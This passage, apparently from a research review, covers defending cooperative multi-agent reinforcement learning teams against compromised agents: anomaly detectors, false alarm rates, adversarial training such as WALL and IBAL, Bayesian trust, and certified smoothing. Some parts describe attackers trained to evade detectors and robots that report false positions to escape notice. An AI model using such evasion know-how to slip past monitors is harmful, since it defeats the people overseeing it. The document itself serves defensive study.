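| Pistonball | 0.999 (100%) | 0.997 (18%) | 0.581 (9%) | 0.907 (91%) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can partly escape detection. This holds for the gradient-based attack in Pistonball, but not for every attack in the table. In Tag, random actions did 91% of the maximum damage, and the detector's AUC against them was 0.843. In World Comm, random actions cut the team's reward by 19%, which the researchers call negligible, and the detector did little better than guessing.

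The attackers trained to evade the detector kept about 90% or more of the damage, but the detector still recognised most of them. Better attackers may be possible. In Multiwalker, a second attacker did less damage than the one in the table and was also easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.954, so its training had evidently not found a good balance between damage and concealment.

The average detection delay was under five steps for the most harmful attacks, even at very low false positive rates. The average covers only attacks the detector caught, so it is not comparable with the delays from 2023.

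The CUSUM test and the covariances both contributed to these results. Against random actions in Multiwalker, replacing CUSUM with a windowed average reduced the AUC from 0.995 to 0.68. Treating the dimensions as independent reduced it to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. The allowance $w$ also needs careful tuning, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 in Multiwalker cut the AUC against random actions to 0.55. An operator who does not know what attack to expect will find it hard to choose $w$.

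The detector also identified both compromised agents when there were two in Multiwalker and Pistonball, with an AUC of at least 0.983. But a single Gaussian can describe normal behaviour poorly. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left and right equally often, the predicted mean points straight at the obstacle. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a central monitor may be necessary in such environments.

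### Robot swarms and traffic lights

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) applies the same principle to robots that spread out to watch an area. A hostile robot can take over a region by moving there, because the others keep their distance from it. A neural network, trained only on simulations of normal behaviour, estimates how likely each movement is given the positions of the other robots and the borders of the area. The best version caught at least 80% of each of five types of hostile robot and flagged fewer than 5% of normal ones. Tests on real robots gave similar results.

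One of these types reported false positions until it reached its target, so the swarm saw only one abnormal movement, when the robot revealed its true position. A detector that relies on reported positions can therefore detect such a robot only after it has taken over the region.

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) compares agents with one another instead of with a record of normal behaviour. Each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection. The detector looks for outliers in how the agents respond to traffic and in how they use their communication links.

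The most useful evidence for detection depended on the attack. In a grid of 25 intersections with 10% of agents compromised, the combined detector had an AUC of 0.843 when the attack inverted the agents' queue readings. Using behaviour alone gave an AUC of 0.917 when the compromised agents coordinated their signals. In a grid of 100 intersections, the combined detector reached 0.982 against coordinated agents and against agents stuck on one signal. Comparing agents in this way suits a grid of similar intersections better than a team with specialised roles, where the only medical unit would look abnormal among the soldiers.

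### Monitoring an agent's own inputs

An agent can also check its own observations, as most detectors for single agents do. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that uses the values a policy network computes just before it chooses an action. The detector records the mean and covariance of these values for each action during normal operation. It then flags an observation if its values are far from normal for every action.

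On six Atari games, the version with robust estimates classified more than 90% of observations correctly when half contained adversarial changes. In one of the games, Breakout, it was only 63% accurate with the weakest random noise. Adversarial changes were probably easier to detect because the attacker computes them to shift the network's output, which also shifts the values the detector monitors.

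Kazari and colleagues adapted this method to teams by letting healthy agents check their own observations for signs that a teammate's actions had been altered. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 in Multiwalker and Tag, little or no better than guessing. The method was designed to find false observations, but the healthy agents' observations were true, if sometimes unusual. Even a successful alarm would not have identified the compromised teammate.

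A single agent's actions can be better evidence of an attack than its inputs. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) record how often each action normally follows another, and raise an alarm when the KL divergence between these frequencies and those in the current episode stays too high. Their detector found all five attacks in Pong without a false alarm. It did worse in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had collected enough actions. It also assumes that the attacker perturbs the observations throughout the episode.

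*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for agents that check their own experience. With enough data, such an agent detects the attack with high probability and raises few false alarms, even if the attack starts late or comes and goes. This holds only if the agent has an information advantage.

Checking an agent's inputs can give a warning before it acts on false data, while a teammate's check can give one only afterwards. However, the inputs may look normal if an attacker has taken over the motors, and an attacker who controls the whole robot could also switch off its detector. In those cases, only an outside observer can detect the attack.

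### False alarms

A detector can have an excellent AUC and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks, has a 1% false positive rate per episode, and one episode in a thousand is attacked. In a thousand episodes, it raises about ten false alarms and one correct alarm.

Lischke, Rahman and colleagues had this problem even when attacks were common (*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Their central detector saw the states and actions of all agents, and they trained it on examples of the attack. When the attack covered a quarter of an episode, the detector caught between 83% and 95% of the anomalies, but in five of six settings only 28% to 39% of its alarms were correct. If a quarter of the tested steps were attacked, it must have flagged about half or more of the normal steps in those five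 settings. They attribute the false alarms to training data in which half of the examples were attacks. Their system sends many of the flagged cases to a person, who would have a lot to check.

Monitoring more agents produces more false alarms, just as repeated testing does. If each of ten healthy agents independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm per episode, the chance of at least one is 9.6%. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 20 monitored agents that each trigger four to six borderline alerts an hour, or 80 to 120 in total. Operators may then be slow to investigate a real one.

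In most of the tests by Kazari and colleagues, an alarm from any one teammate was enough to flag an agent. They suggest requiring several teammates to agree instead. If nine teammates each had an independent false alarm rate of 1%, requiring two alarms would reduce the team's rate from 8.6% to 0.3%. The real improvement would be smaller, since teammates who see the same unusual event may make the same mistake. Requiring two alarms would also stop a single compromised agent from getting a healthy teammate excluded by raising a false alarm, but the team would miss a compromised agent that only one teammate could see.

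An operator also has to choose the threshold without knowing how many agents are compromised. Murimi gave the detectors this number, and they flagged that many agents. The paper leaves the choice of threshold for real use to future work.

### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the agent. Tekgul and colleagues suspended a game of Pong when their detector raised the alarm, and the attacked agent lost none of ten games, though they counted suspended games as not lost. Stopping a drone in the air or a controller that keeps a power grid's voltage steady could cause an accident.

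The team can also exclude a suspected agent. Murimi's system cuts the communication links to flagged agents without retraining the others. This stops false messages, but the attacker still controls the traffic lights at the compromised intersection.

Removing an agent can do as much harm as the attack. In tests by Lee, Kang and colleagues, an ordinary team of three marines never won with one member disabled, but a team of nine mixed units still won most of its battles. Removing a marine from the smaller team because of a false alarm would therefore lose the battle even without an attacker. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that faults occur in different agents at different times, so the situations that follow vary greatly and are hard to learn from.

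Responding gradually reduces the harm from mistakes. In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), robots become more confident about whether a neighbour is malicious as evidence accumulates, because a single transmission is too unreliable to settle the question. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) combines evidence from messages and behaviour to decide which robots remain part of a routing plan. However, waiting for more evidence gives a real attacker more time.

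Excluding an agent or updating the policies also changes what counts as normal behaviour. Kazari and colleagues train their predictors for one fixed set of policies, so each policy update requires new episodes and retraining. Ten agents that all watch each other need 90 predictors. If the agents have similar observations, all the watchers of an agent can share one predictor, which reduces the total to ten. Sharing hardly affected accuracy in the 2025 tests.

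If an attack is under way while the team collects the new episodes, the predictors may learn to treat it as normal. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with a single agent that kept learning. They regularly updated the detector on recent data, leaving out episodes in which it flagged at least half of the observations. A second detector, trained on the flagged data, checked the first one's decisions. But the agent saw no abnormal observations during the first half of its training, and an operator may not be able to guarantee that.

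Some recent methods prepare a team for compromised agents without trying to identify them. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), the team learns to plan for the worst actions a hidden group of agents could take. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, study policies for teams that do not know what an attacker wants. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) prepares agents for malfunctioning teammates by making selected agents fail during training.

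## Does training against attacks make a team robust?

A team can also prepare for attacks in advance by practising against a simulated attacker. This adversarial training can help even if nobody detects the attack or knows which agent is compromised. It looks for the joint policy that earns the most under the worst attack the budget allows:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\hat{\pi} \in \mathcal{B}} \; J(\pi, \hat{\pi}).$$

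Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the attacker's policy, $\mathcal{B}$ contains every attacker within the budget, and $J(\pi, \hat{\pi})$ is the team's expected return when it faces that attacker.

Suppose a team can choose between two policies. The first has a return of 18 under attack A and 4 under attack B, while the second has returns of 12 and 11. Training against attack A alone favours the first policy. The max-min solution is the second, because its worst return is 11 rather than 4. If the returns without an attack are 20 for the first policy and 17 for the second, the team gives up 3 points by choosing the more robust policy when there is no attack.

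Searching all of $\mathcal{B}$ is infeasible in realistic tasks, so each method trains against a selection of attackers.

### One round of training

Lee, Hwang and colleagues pair their Wolfpack attack with a training method called WALL. It starts from a QMIX team that has already trained for a million steps without attacks, and each round has four steps:

1. The agents play, usually taking the actions with the highest Q-values and sometimes exploring at random.
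2. At a moment when the predicted damage is high, the attacker launches a Wolfpack attack, with replacement actions that minimise the team's estimated value $Q_{tot}$.
3. QMIX updates the agents' networks from the recorded episodes, just as in ordinary training. Behaviour that earns reward despite the interference gains value.
4. The attacker updates the network that it uses to predict future states.

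Lee, Kang and colleagues prove that, for a given attacker, the attacked task is equivalent to another Dec-POMDP in which the interference is part of the environment. Any algorithm for ordinary teams can therefore train on it without changes. In WALL, however, the attacker relies on $Q_{tot}$, which changes as the team learns, so the team's environment keeps changing too.

### Which attacker to train against

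M3DDPG, a method from 2019, has each agent assume that all the others will make the worst possible small change to their actions. It approximates this change with a single gradient step,

$$\mathbf{a}'_{-i} = \mathbf{a}_{-i} - \eta \nabla_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

which is cheap but can miss much worse actions further away. *ROMAX* (2021), which proposes a different approximation, compared M3DDPG with plain MADDPG in tasks with opponents. M3DDPG had the better combined score in one task (−1.53 against −2.19) but a slightly worse one in another (−1.55 against −1.46).

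Another method, RARL, trains an attacker alongside the team, but the team may then learn to beat only that attacker. RAP therefore trains several attackers and picks one at random each time. ROMANCE also rewards attackers for behaving differently from one another, as well as for doing damage. It keeps an archive of them and regularly replaces those that are weak or too similar to others. The resulting set is called EGA.

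Training against the most harmful attack does not always produce the most robust team. WALL varies its attacks by choosing the first victim at random. In tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, this produced more robust teams than always starting with the agent whose bad action would lower $Q_{tot}$ most, even though starting with that agent sometimes made the attack stronger. Training was also less effective when the attacks came only at the most damaging moments.

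Lee, Kang and colleagues vary the attack more widely in IBAL, the training method built on their interaction-breaking attack. At the start of each episode, IBAL splits the team into two random groups that lose sight of each other. The attack also alters the actions of the smaller group. This group can be empty, in which case the team plays without an attack. Whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%, IBAL raises the maximum attack frequency by a tenth.

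An attack that is too strong can prevent learning. In the battle with eight marines a side, WALL worked best when the attacker attacked three helpers, and learning deteriorated when it attacked four. IBAL also did worse when the attacked group was too large or when too many readings were missing.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

In the tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, WALL teams won 93.4% of their battles under the Wolfpack attack, compared with 39.4% for ordinary QMIX teams. Without an attack, WALL teams won 99.4% and QMIX teams 98.7%. The attackers in these tests followed the same method as those in training but came from different random seeds. WALL also helped against EGA, a different kind of attack. WALL teams won 93.6% of their battles under EGA, compared with 87.5% for ROMANCE teams, which had trained against it. The gains against the Wolfpack attack were similar for teams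 that used two other learning algorithms, VDN and QPLEX.

Lee, Kang and colleagues later tested how far this robustness extends. The table gives win rates averaged over the six SMAC battles in their results. The team in the second row was trained against small false readings calculated from the gradient of its Q-values.

| Trained against | No attack | Random changes | False readings | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
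|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (QMIX) | 97% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| False readings | 97% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| EGA (ROMANCE) | 98% | 83% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 98% | 85% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| Interaction-breaking (IBAL) | 99% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

Every kind of training helped at least a little against every attack, but WALL teams still won only 14% of battles under the interaction-breaking attack. In the battle with nine mixed units, they won 18.8%, the same as ordinary teams. An operator who had tested WALL only under the first five conditions in the table would have expected it to win at least 85% of the time.

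The interaction-breaking attack erases readings, which WALL teams had never experienced. It can also alter actions throughout a battle, while a Wolfpack attack lasts only a few steps. The tests do not isolate the effect of each difference, so WALL may have failed because the attack was unfamiliar, because it was larger, or for both reasons.

IBAL teams did well in every column, perhaps because they had trained with both missing readings and replaced actions. Teams that trained with only one of these were clearly less robust. Under the Wolfpack attack, IBAL was still 6 percentage points behind WALL, and 13 points behind in the battle with three marines (70% against 83%).

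Lee, Kang and colleagues also tested teams in altered battles with no attacker. With one unit disabled, IBAL teams won 80% of battles on average, WALL teams 38% and ordinary teams 25%. This comparison favours IBAL, because disabling a unit resembles the interaction-breaking attack and because the researchers used battles with a disabled unit to choose some of IBAL's settings. When every unit instead started with 20% less health, IBAL's lead over WALL was much smaller, at 55% to 47%.

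Recorded battles show some of what the teams had learned. When the attack drove a medical unit away from the soldiers, wounded soldiers in an IBAL team went to it for treatment and then returned to the fight. Soldiers rarely learn to do this in ordinary training because the medical unit normally stays with them. In a WALL team, the marines that weren't under attack spread out, which dispersed the enemy's fire.

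### Learning whom to trust

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds an estimate of which agent is compromised into the policy. WALL and IBAL do not explicitly make this estimate. In a Bayesian game, players are uncertain about each other's type, which here is either healthy or Byzantine. Each agent starts with a prior belief about the others' types, updates it from what it observes, and chooses its actions accordingly.

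Suppose a robot believes there is a 12.5% chance that a certain teammate is compromised. The teammate then does something that a compromised robot would do 60% of the time and a healthy one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

$$\frac{0.125 \times 0.6}{0.125 \times 0.6 + 0.875 \times 0.1} = 0.46.$$

A second such action raises it to 84%.

Suppose also that working with the teammate earns a reward of 10 if the teammate is healthy and nothing if it is compromised, while working alone earns 4 either way. Cooperation is better if the teammate has more than a 40% chance of being healthy. The robot therefore keeps cooperating after the first odd action, when that chance is 54%, but works alone after the second, when it is 16%. A robot that relied only on its prior would cooperate throughout and earn nothing with a compromised teammate.

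In an equilibrium of this game, no healthy agent can expect to do better by changing its policy, given its beliefs, and the adversary cannot do more harm by changing its own. If $\theta$ records which agents are compromised and $V_\theta$ is the team's value in that case, the agents look for policies that achieve

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid h)} \left[ \min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta \right].$$

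Earlier methods in effect average over the prior $p(\theta)$ instead of the updated belief $p(\theta \mid h)$. Li and colleagues prove that a policy that uses the updated belief eventually does at least as well as one that uses the prior, because the belief converges to the truth. Convergence requires the compromised agent's behaviour to be distinguishable from normal behaviour. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes, so a short attack may end before the belief has changed much.

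The best policy may need some randomness. In one test, two agents choose actions for 100 rounds, and the state determines whether they score by matching or by differing. A compromised partner that could predict the healthy agent's choice could spoil every round. If the healthy agent chooses at random, it can still score in half of them.

A deployed agent cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because it has no access to its teammates' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief from the agent's own history. The simulator tracks which agent is compromised, so it can supply the correct answer during training. The network works like the teammate-based detectors above, except that it passes a probability to the policy instead of raising an alarm. The agent can then act more cautiously even when the probability of an attack is low.

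No agent is compromised in half of the training episodes, and exactly one is compromised from start to finish in the other half. The method therefore assumes at most one compromised agent per episode, which excludes both the Wolfpack attack and attacks that change their victim at every step. Li and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend the method to such cases, but they did not test this.

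For each test, they froze the trained team and trained a new attacker against it. This is stricter than reusing an attacker trained against another team, because the new attacker can learn to exploit this team's own weaknesses. The three tasks were the matching game, a foraging game with four agents, and a SMAC battle of four marines against three, in which losing one marine still leaves the team with an even fight.

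In all three tasks, the team with updated beliefs scored close to the maximum possible under attack. It did about as well as a team told which agent was compromised, and without an attack it performed on par with the ordinary algorithm. Across a wider range of attacks and faults, it scored on average 25% more than the other methods in the SMAC battle and about 6% more in the other two tasks. The foraging result does not cover physical obstruction, because the researchers switched off collisions between agents.

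In a comparison team without beliefs, the compromised marine moved forward and two wounded marines retreated, apparently trusting it to cover them. This left another badly wounded marine exposed, and the enemy killed it.

The team with beliefs also withstood false observations, although it had trained only against altered actions. Li and colleagues explain that false observations do harm by changing actions, so training against altered actions also protects partly against false observations. A method trained against false observations did not withstand altered actions. Similarly, in the SMAC table, training against the Wolfpack attack, which alters only actions, raised the win rate under false observations from 74% to 89%, while training against false observations barely helped against EGA.

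### Making agents less sensitive

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective so that the team learns policies with a desired property. ERNIE, a method from 2023, penalises an agent whose behaviour changes sharply when its observation changes slightly. The penalty for agent $i$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i + \delta) \,\|\, \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\big),$$

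where $D$ can be the KL divergence. Suppose the worst permitted error raises a robot's probability of turning left from 10% to 60%, with one alternative action. The penalty is then 0.75. If the error raises the probability only to 12%, the penalty is 0.002.

Lower sensitivity also tightens some limits on the damage an attack can do. Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on how much a one-step attack can raise the safety cost. This limit is proportional to $L$, the maximum rate at which action probabilities change with the readings, so halving $L$ halves the limit. But a robot should respond to some small differences in readings, such as the last few centimetres before a collision, and too strong a penalty on sensitivity would suppress that response too.

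Lee, Kang and colleagues found that ERNIE raised the average win rate under gradient-based false readings from 74% to 85%. Under the interaction-breaking attack, its win rate was only 7%, compared with 6% for ordinary training. Keeping an agent steady under small errors offers little protection when the attack erases many readings or replaces the agent's actions.

Other regularisers use mutual information to limit how strongly agents depend on one another. One possible form is

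$$J(\pi) - \lambda \sum_i I(h_i; a_i),$$

where the second term penalises each agent for letting its history, including what it has seen of its teammates, determine its action. In the navigation attack of Liu and colleagues, a teammate stopped between two landmarks after the compromised agent moved away. A less reactive agent might have stayed on course. But it might also have failed to take over a landmark from a teammate that had broken down, so the weight $\lambda$ involves a trade-off between being hard to mislead and being able to help.

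### Side effects

Adversarial training could make a team worse when nobody attacks it, as in the example with returns of 20 and 17. The SMAC results for WALL and IBAL show no such loss, but ordinary QMIX teams already won about 97% of these battles, and a win rate does not show how narrowly a team won. SMACv2 is a better test because the units and starting positions vary between battles and ordinary teams win much less often. In three SMACv2 scenarios with no attack, IBAL raised the win rate from 61% to 78%, 45% to 52% and 55% to 77%. Practice with disrupted teammates may have helped the agents cope with unfamiliar situations in general, although the results varied widely between training runs.

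Some methods reduced performance when there was no attack. In tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, RARL teams had a win rate of 92.5% without an attack, compared with 98.7% for ordinary teams. Including some training episodes without attacks may prevent this. IBAL includes such episodes, and Li and colleagues use them for half of their training. They also save a new version of the team only if it is more robust and earns no less cooperative reward.

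Instability is a more serious problem. Two learners with opposed aims can cycle instead of settling, and RARL's results varied greatly between runs. In the battle with nine mixed units, its win rate without an attack averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Li and colleagues prove that their method converges if a stable equilibrium exists and the attacker learns much faster than the team, so that the attacker has almost finished adapting before the team changes. In practice, a higher learning rate made the attacker unstable, so they gave both sides the same rate and updated the attacker in every round but the team only in every fifth or tenth.

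Agents can also learn to distrust healthy teammates. M3DDPG and *ROMAX* treat all other agents as adversaries. Li and colleagues consider this too cautious because an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team. When they gave M3DDPG a large perturbation budget, it could not learn to cooperate. They did not measure distrust separately, but their own agents performed well without an attack, which suggests that beliefs can limit distrust.

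Their training prior could still make agents too suspicious. Half of the training episodes contain an attack, but attacks may be far rarer in real use. Evidence that makes an attack 90% likely under the training prior makes it only 0.9% likely if one episode in a thousand is attacked. The damage depends on how often healthy teammates behave oddly and how much caution reduces the team's performance.

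Adversarial training can also take more than twice as long as ordinary training. Lee, Kang and colleagues timed ten million steps on the same machine and averaged the results over four SMAC battles.

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| QMIX without attacks | 47 hours |
| ERNIE | 51 hours |
| IBAL | 56 hours |
| ROMANCE | 100 hours |
| WALL | 100 hours |

ROMANCE has to train a population of attackers, while WALL trains Transformers, neural networks that process sequences, to predict when an attack would do the most damage. IBAL estimates how much each reading reveals about each teammate and saves time by reusing these estimates whenever the groups change. The table leaves out the search for suitable settings, such as the number of agents to attack. The best values differed between battles, so finding them for a new task may require several training runs.

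## What can be guaranteed under attack?

The win rates of adversarially trained teams measure how well the teams did against the attacks researchers ran. These results may not carry over to other attacks, as WALL's failure under the interaction-breaking attack showed.

A certificate is a proof that a guarantee holds for every perturbation within a stated budget, including those from attacks not yet invented. Two came up earlier, one for the robust aggregation of gradients and one for the safety cost of a one-step attack. Others cover a deployed team's actions and, under stricter conditions, its return.

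### Randomised smoothing

The commonest way to certify an action works with any policy network:

1. Add random noise to every reading in the observation, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Record which action the policy picks for this noisy copy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the action that came up most often.

The result is a new, smoothed policy. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent action and $p_B$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The smoothed policy's choice then cannot change as long as the total change to the observation is no longer than

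$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal quantity stays below with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

The proof relies on the overlap between noisy copies of the true observation and the false one. If the two observations are close, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the policy's action probabilities must be similar for both. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of length $r$ can lower the leading action's probability from 0.9 to $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$ at worst. For $\sigma = 0.5$, this bound falls to 0.5 at $r = 0.64$, where the second most likely action could become equally likely.

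Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker could change one reading by 0.64, or each of 96 readings by about 0.065, without changing the action.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the leading action's probability stays high enough. If doubling $\sigma$ to 1 cut that probability to 0.7, the radius would shrink to 0.52.

The probabilities must also be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. If an action is selected in 9,000 of 10,000 draws, one can be 99% confident that its true probability is at least 0.893, which gives a radius of 0.62.

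Smoothing adds computing time, because every decision takes thousands of passes through the network, and it can reduce reward. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) found that earlier smoothed agents in single-agent tasks earned very little reward even without an attack, and did little or no better than unsmoothed agents under attack. Its own training methods reduced this loss of reward.

### From one action to a whole team

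A team needs a certificate for every agent at every step, and all of them must hold. As with false alarms, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of certificates. If each certificate has 99% confidence and errors are independent, ten certificates are all correct only about 90% of the time. Four agents acting for 64 steps need 256 certificates, and the chance that all are correct falls to about 8%.

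The simplest remedy is to allow each statement a smaller chance of error. If each of 256 statements has at most a 0.004% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 1%. This hardly affects clear decisions, and the action that won 9,000 of 10,000 draws keeps a radius of 0.61. But it matters more for close decisions. An action that won 5,150 draws passes a test for being the majority choice at the 1% level but fails it at the 0.004% level.

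Certifying an action also does not guarantee the team's return. If every action is certified at every step, the attack changes no actions and the team gets the return that the smoothed policies would have achieved without it, which may be low. If one action is uncertified, the attack may change it and lead the team into situations that no certificate covers, or the change may be harmless, as when a robot goes the other way round an empty shelf.

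### Certified smoothing for cooperative teams

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) presented what they describe as the first certificates for cooperative teams. They smooth each agent's choice separately and give the team the radius of its least robust agent. If three agents have radii of 0.64, 0.50 and 0.12, the team's guarantee holds as long as an attacker changes each agent's observation by no more than 0.12.

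They consider the stricter error allowance too conservative and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. Each agent gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this clear if its leading action were not the majority choice. The procedure sorts the $N$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/N$, and certifies the agents with the $k$ smallest p-values. Suppose four agents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The procedure certifies three of them, while the stricter rule, which limits each p-value to 0.0025, certifies only one.

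The guarantee is weaker because the procedure limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued, rather than the chance that at least one is false. The team's radius also excludes agents that fail the test, and an attacker could still change what those agents do.

Mu and colleagues multiply each p-value by the agent's importance before the test, so less important agents pass more easily. They define importance as the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average Q-value of the actions the agent might have taken, with its teammates' actions fixed. But importance is in units of reward, so rescaling the rewards could change which agents pass.

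Mu and colleagues bound the return with a tree search. Wherever they cannot certify an agent's action, the search branches to follow both the agent's most frequent action and its second most frequent. The guaranteed reward is the lowest total reward at the end of any branch. Ten such forks in a row give 1,024 branches. When rewards are never negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its reward exceeds the lowest total found so far. The search follows only one next state for each joint action, so it suits a deterministic environment better than a random one.

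The experiments used two small games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four, and drew 10,000 noisy samples per decision. The table gives the results for $\sigma = 0.1$. VDN, a simpler method related to QMIX, adds up the agents' values.

| Team | Certified radius | Guaranteed reward | Reward under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
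| Switch, VDN | 0.036 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The guaranteed rewards are equal to or just below what the team earned under a real attack, so the bounds are tight in these games. A guarantee may still be of little use, as in the last row, where the QMIX team in Switch is guaranteed only to earn at least −20.

The radii are also very small. Lin and colleagues defeated a SMAC team by altering readings by a total of 8.3 across 96 features, a Euclidean length of at least 0.85. That is more than 20 times the largest radius in the table, though the games differ. These certificates rule out harm from slight sensor errors but do not cover attacks as large as those that have defeated teams.

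For single agents, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) seeks lower bounds on a measure of return that takes risk into account.

### Training for a larger radius

The smoothing formula can also be used as a training target. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, trained four agents to reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid. Each agent sees a five-by-five window, and all four use the same policy, so they all have the same weaknesses.

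The first method is adversarial training with penalties for reacting strongly to small changes, much like ERNIE's. The attacks come from a frozen copy of the original policy, because training against an attacker that kept changing had reduced the team's behaviour to a rigid routine. Ahmed also kept the version of the policy that did best under attack in validation tests, rather than the usual choice of the one with the highest ordinary reward.

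The second method continues this training with an extra term that rewards a larger certified radius. The third, included for comparison, trains a new policy to imitate the finished one while maximising its radius. Ahmed tested all of them in 21 attack settings, including gradient attacks and several kinds of sensor noise, with 30 episodes each. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals.

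| Training | Success, no attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial, then radius term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial, then imitation for radius | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest radius performed worst. With 500 samples per state, no radius could exceed about 0.22, so this policy must have chosen the same action for almost every noisy copy of a state, but that action was often wrong. Ahmed's explanation is that the imitating policy reached states that the original policy's demonstrations did not include.

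None of the success rates is a guarantee. The certified radius applies only to a smoothed version of each policy. Smoothing cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy, which has no certificate. Even the smoothed version would be certified only against much weaker attacks than those in the tests. Changing all 75 readings by 0.2 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.73, about twelve times the certified radius of 0.141.

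The results are encouraging as measurements, but narrow. The radius term raised success in the worst setting by 18 points while the average radius hardly changed, so a larger radius does not explain the gain. This stage of training also used a higher share of attacked inputs, which may have helped. The ordinary policy's 2.5% success rate is puzzling because a stronger attack did less damage. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% to a one-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20, but the same policy kept a 72.5% success rate against a ten-step attack with the same budget and five random starts. Against the ten-step attack, the best policy succeeded 82.5% of the time at a budget of 0.20 and 75.8% at 0.30.

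### Voting over messages

Smoothing gives guarantees only for changes of limited size, but an attacker who controls a communication link can replace a message entirely. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, instead assume a limit on the number of false messages. An agent in a team of $N$ receives $N - 1$ messages, and the attacker may change any $C$ of them in any way, provided that $C$ is less than half of $N - 1$.

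During training, the agent acts on a random subset of $k$ messages at each step. After deployment, it runs the same policy on every subset of $k$ messages and takes the action with the most votes. With ten agents and $k = 2$, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs are clean and 15 contain at least one false message. The policy must therefore have chosen any action with 16 or more votes from at least one clean pair.

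If the winning action has enough votes at every step, the agent earns at least the lowest return that its policy could get from clean subsets of messages without an attack. The agent can check the vote count at each step without knowing which messages are false. But this lowest return may be far below the average. If the winning action has 16 votes, 15 could come from pairs with false messages, so an attacker can help a poor suggestion from a single clean pair win.

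For continuous actions, the agent takes the median of the suggestions in each dimension. If more than half of the subsets are clean, the median lies between two clean suggestions. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car: if clean messages suggest 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe. Steering round an obstacle is less forgiving, since a value between two safe ones may be unsafe. Their bound on the lost return accordingly grows with how much rewards and next states can differ within the range of clean suggestions:

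$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1 - \gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward, $\epsilon_P$ the largest difference in the probabilities of the next state, and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of 10, even if the transition probabilities don't differ.

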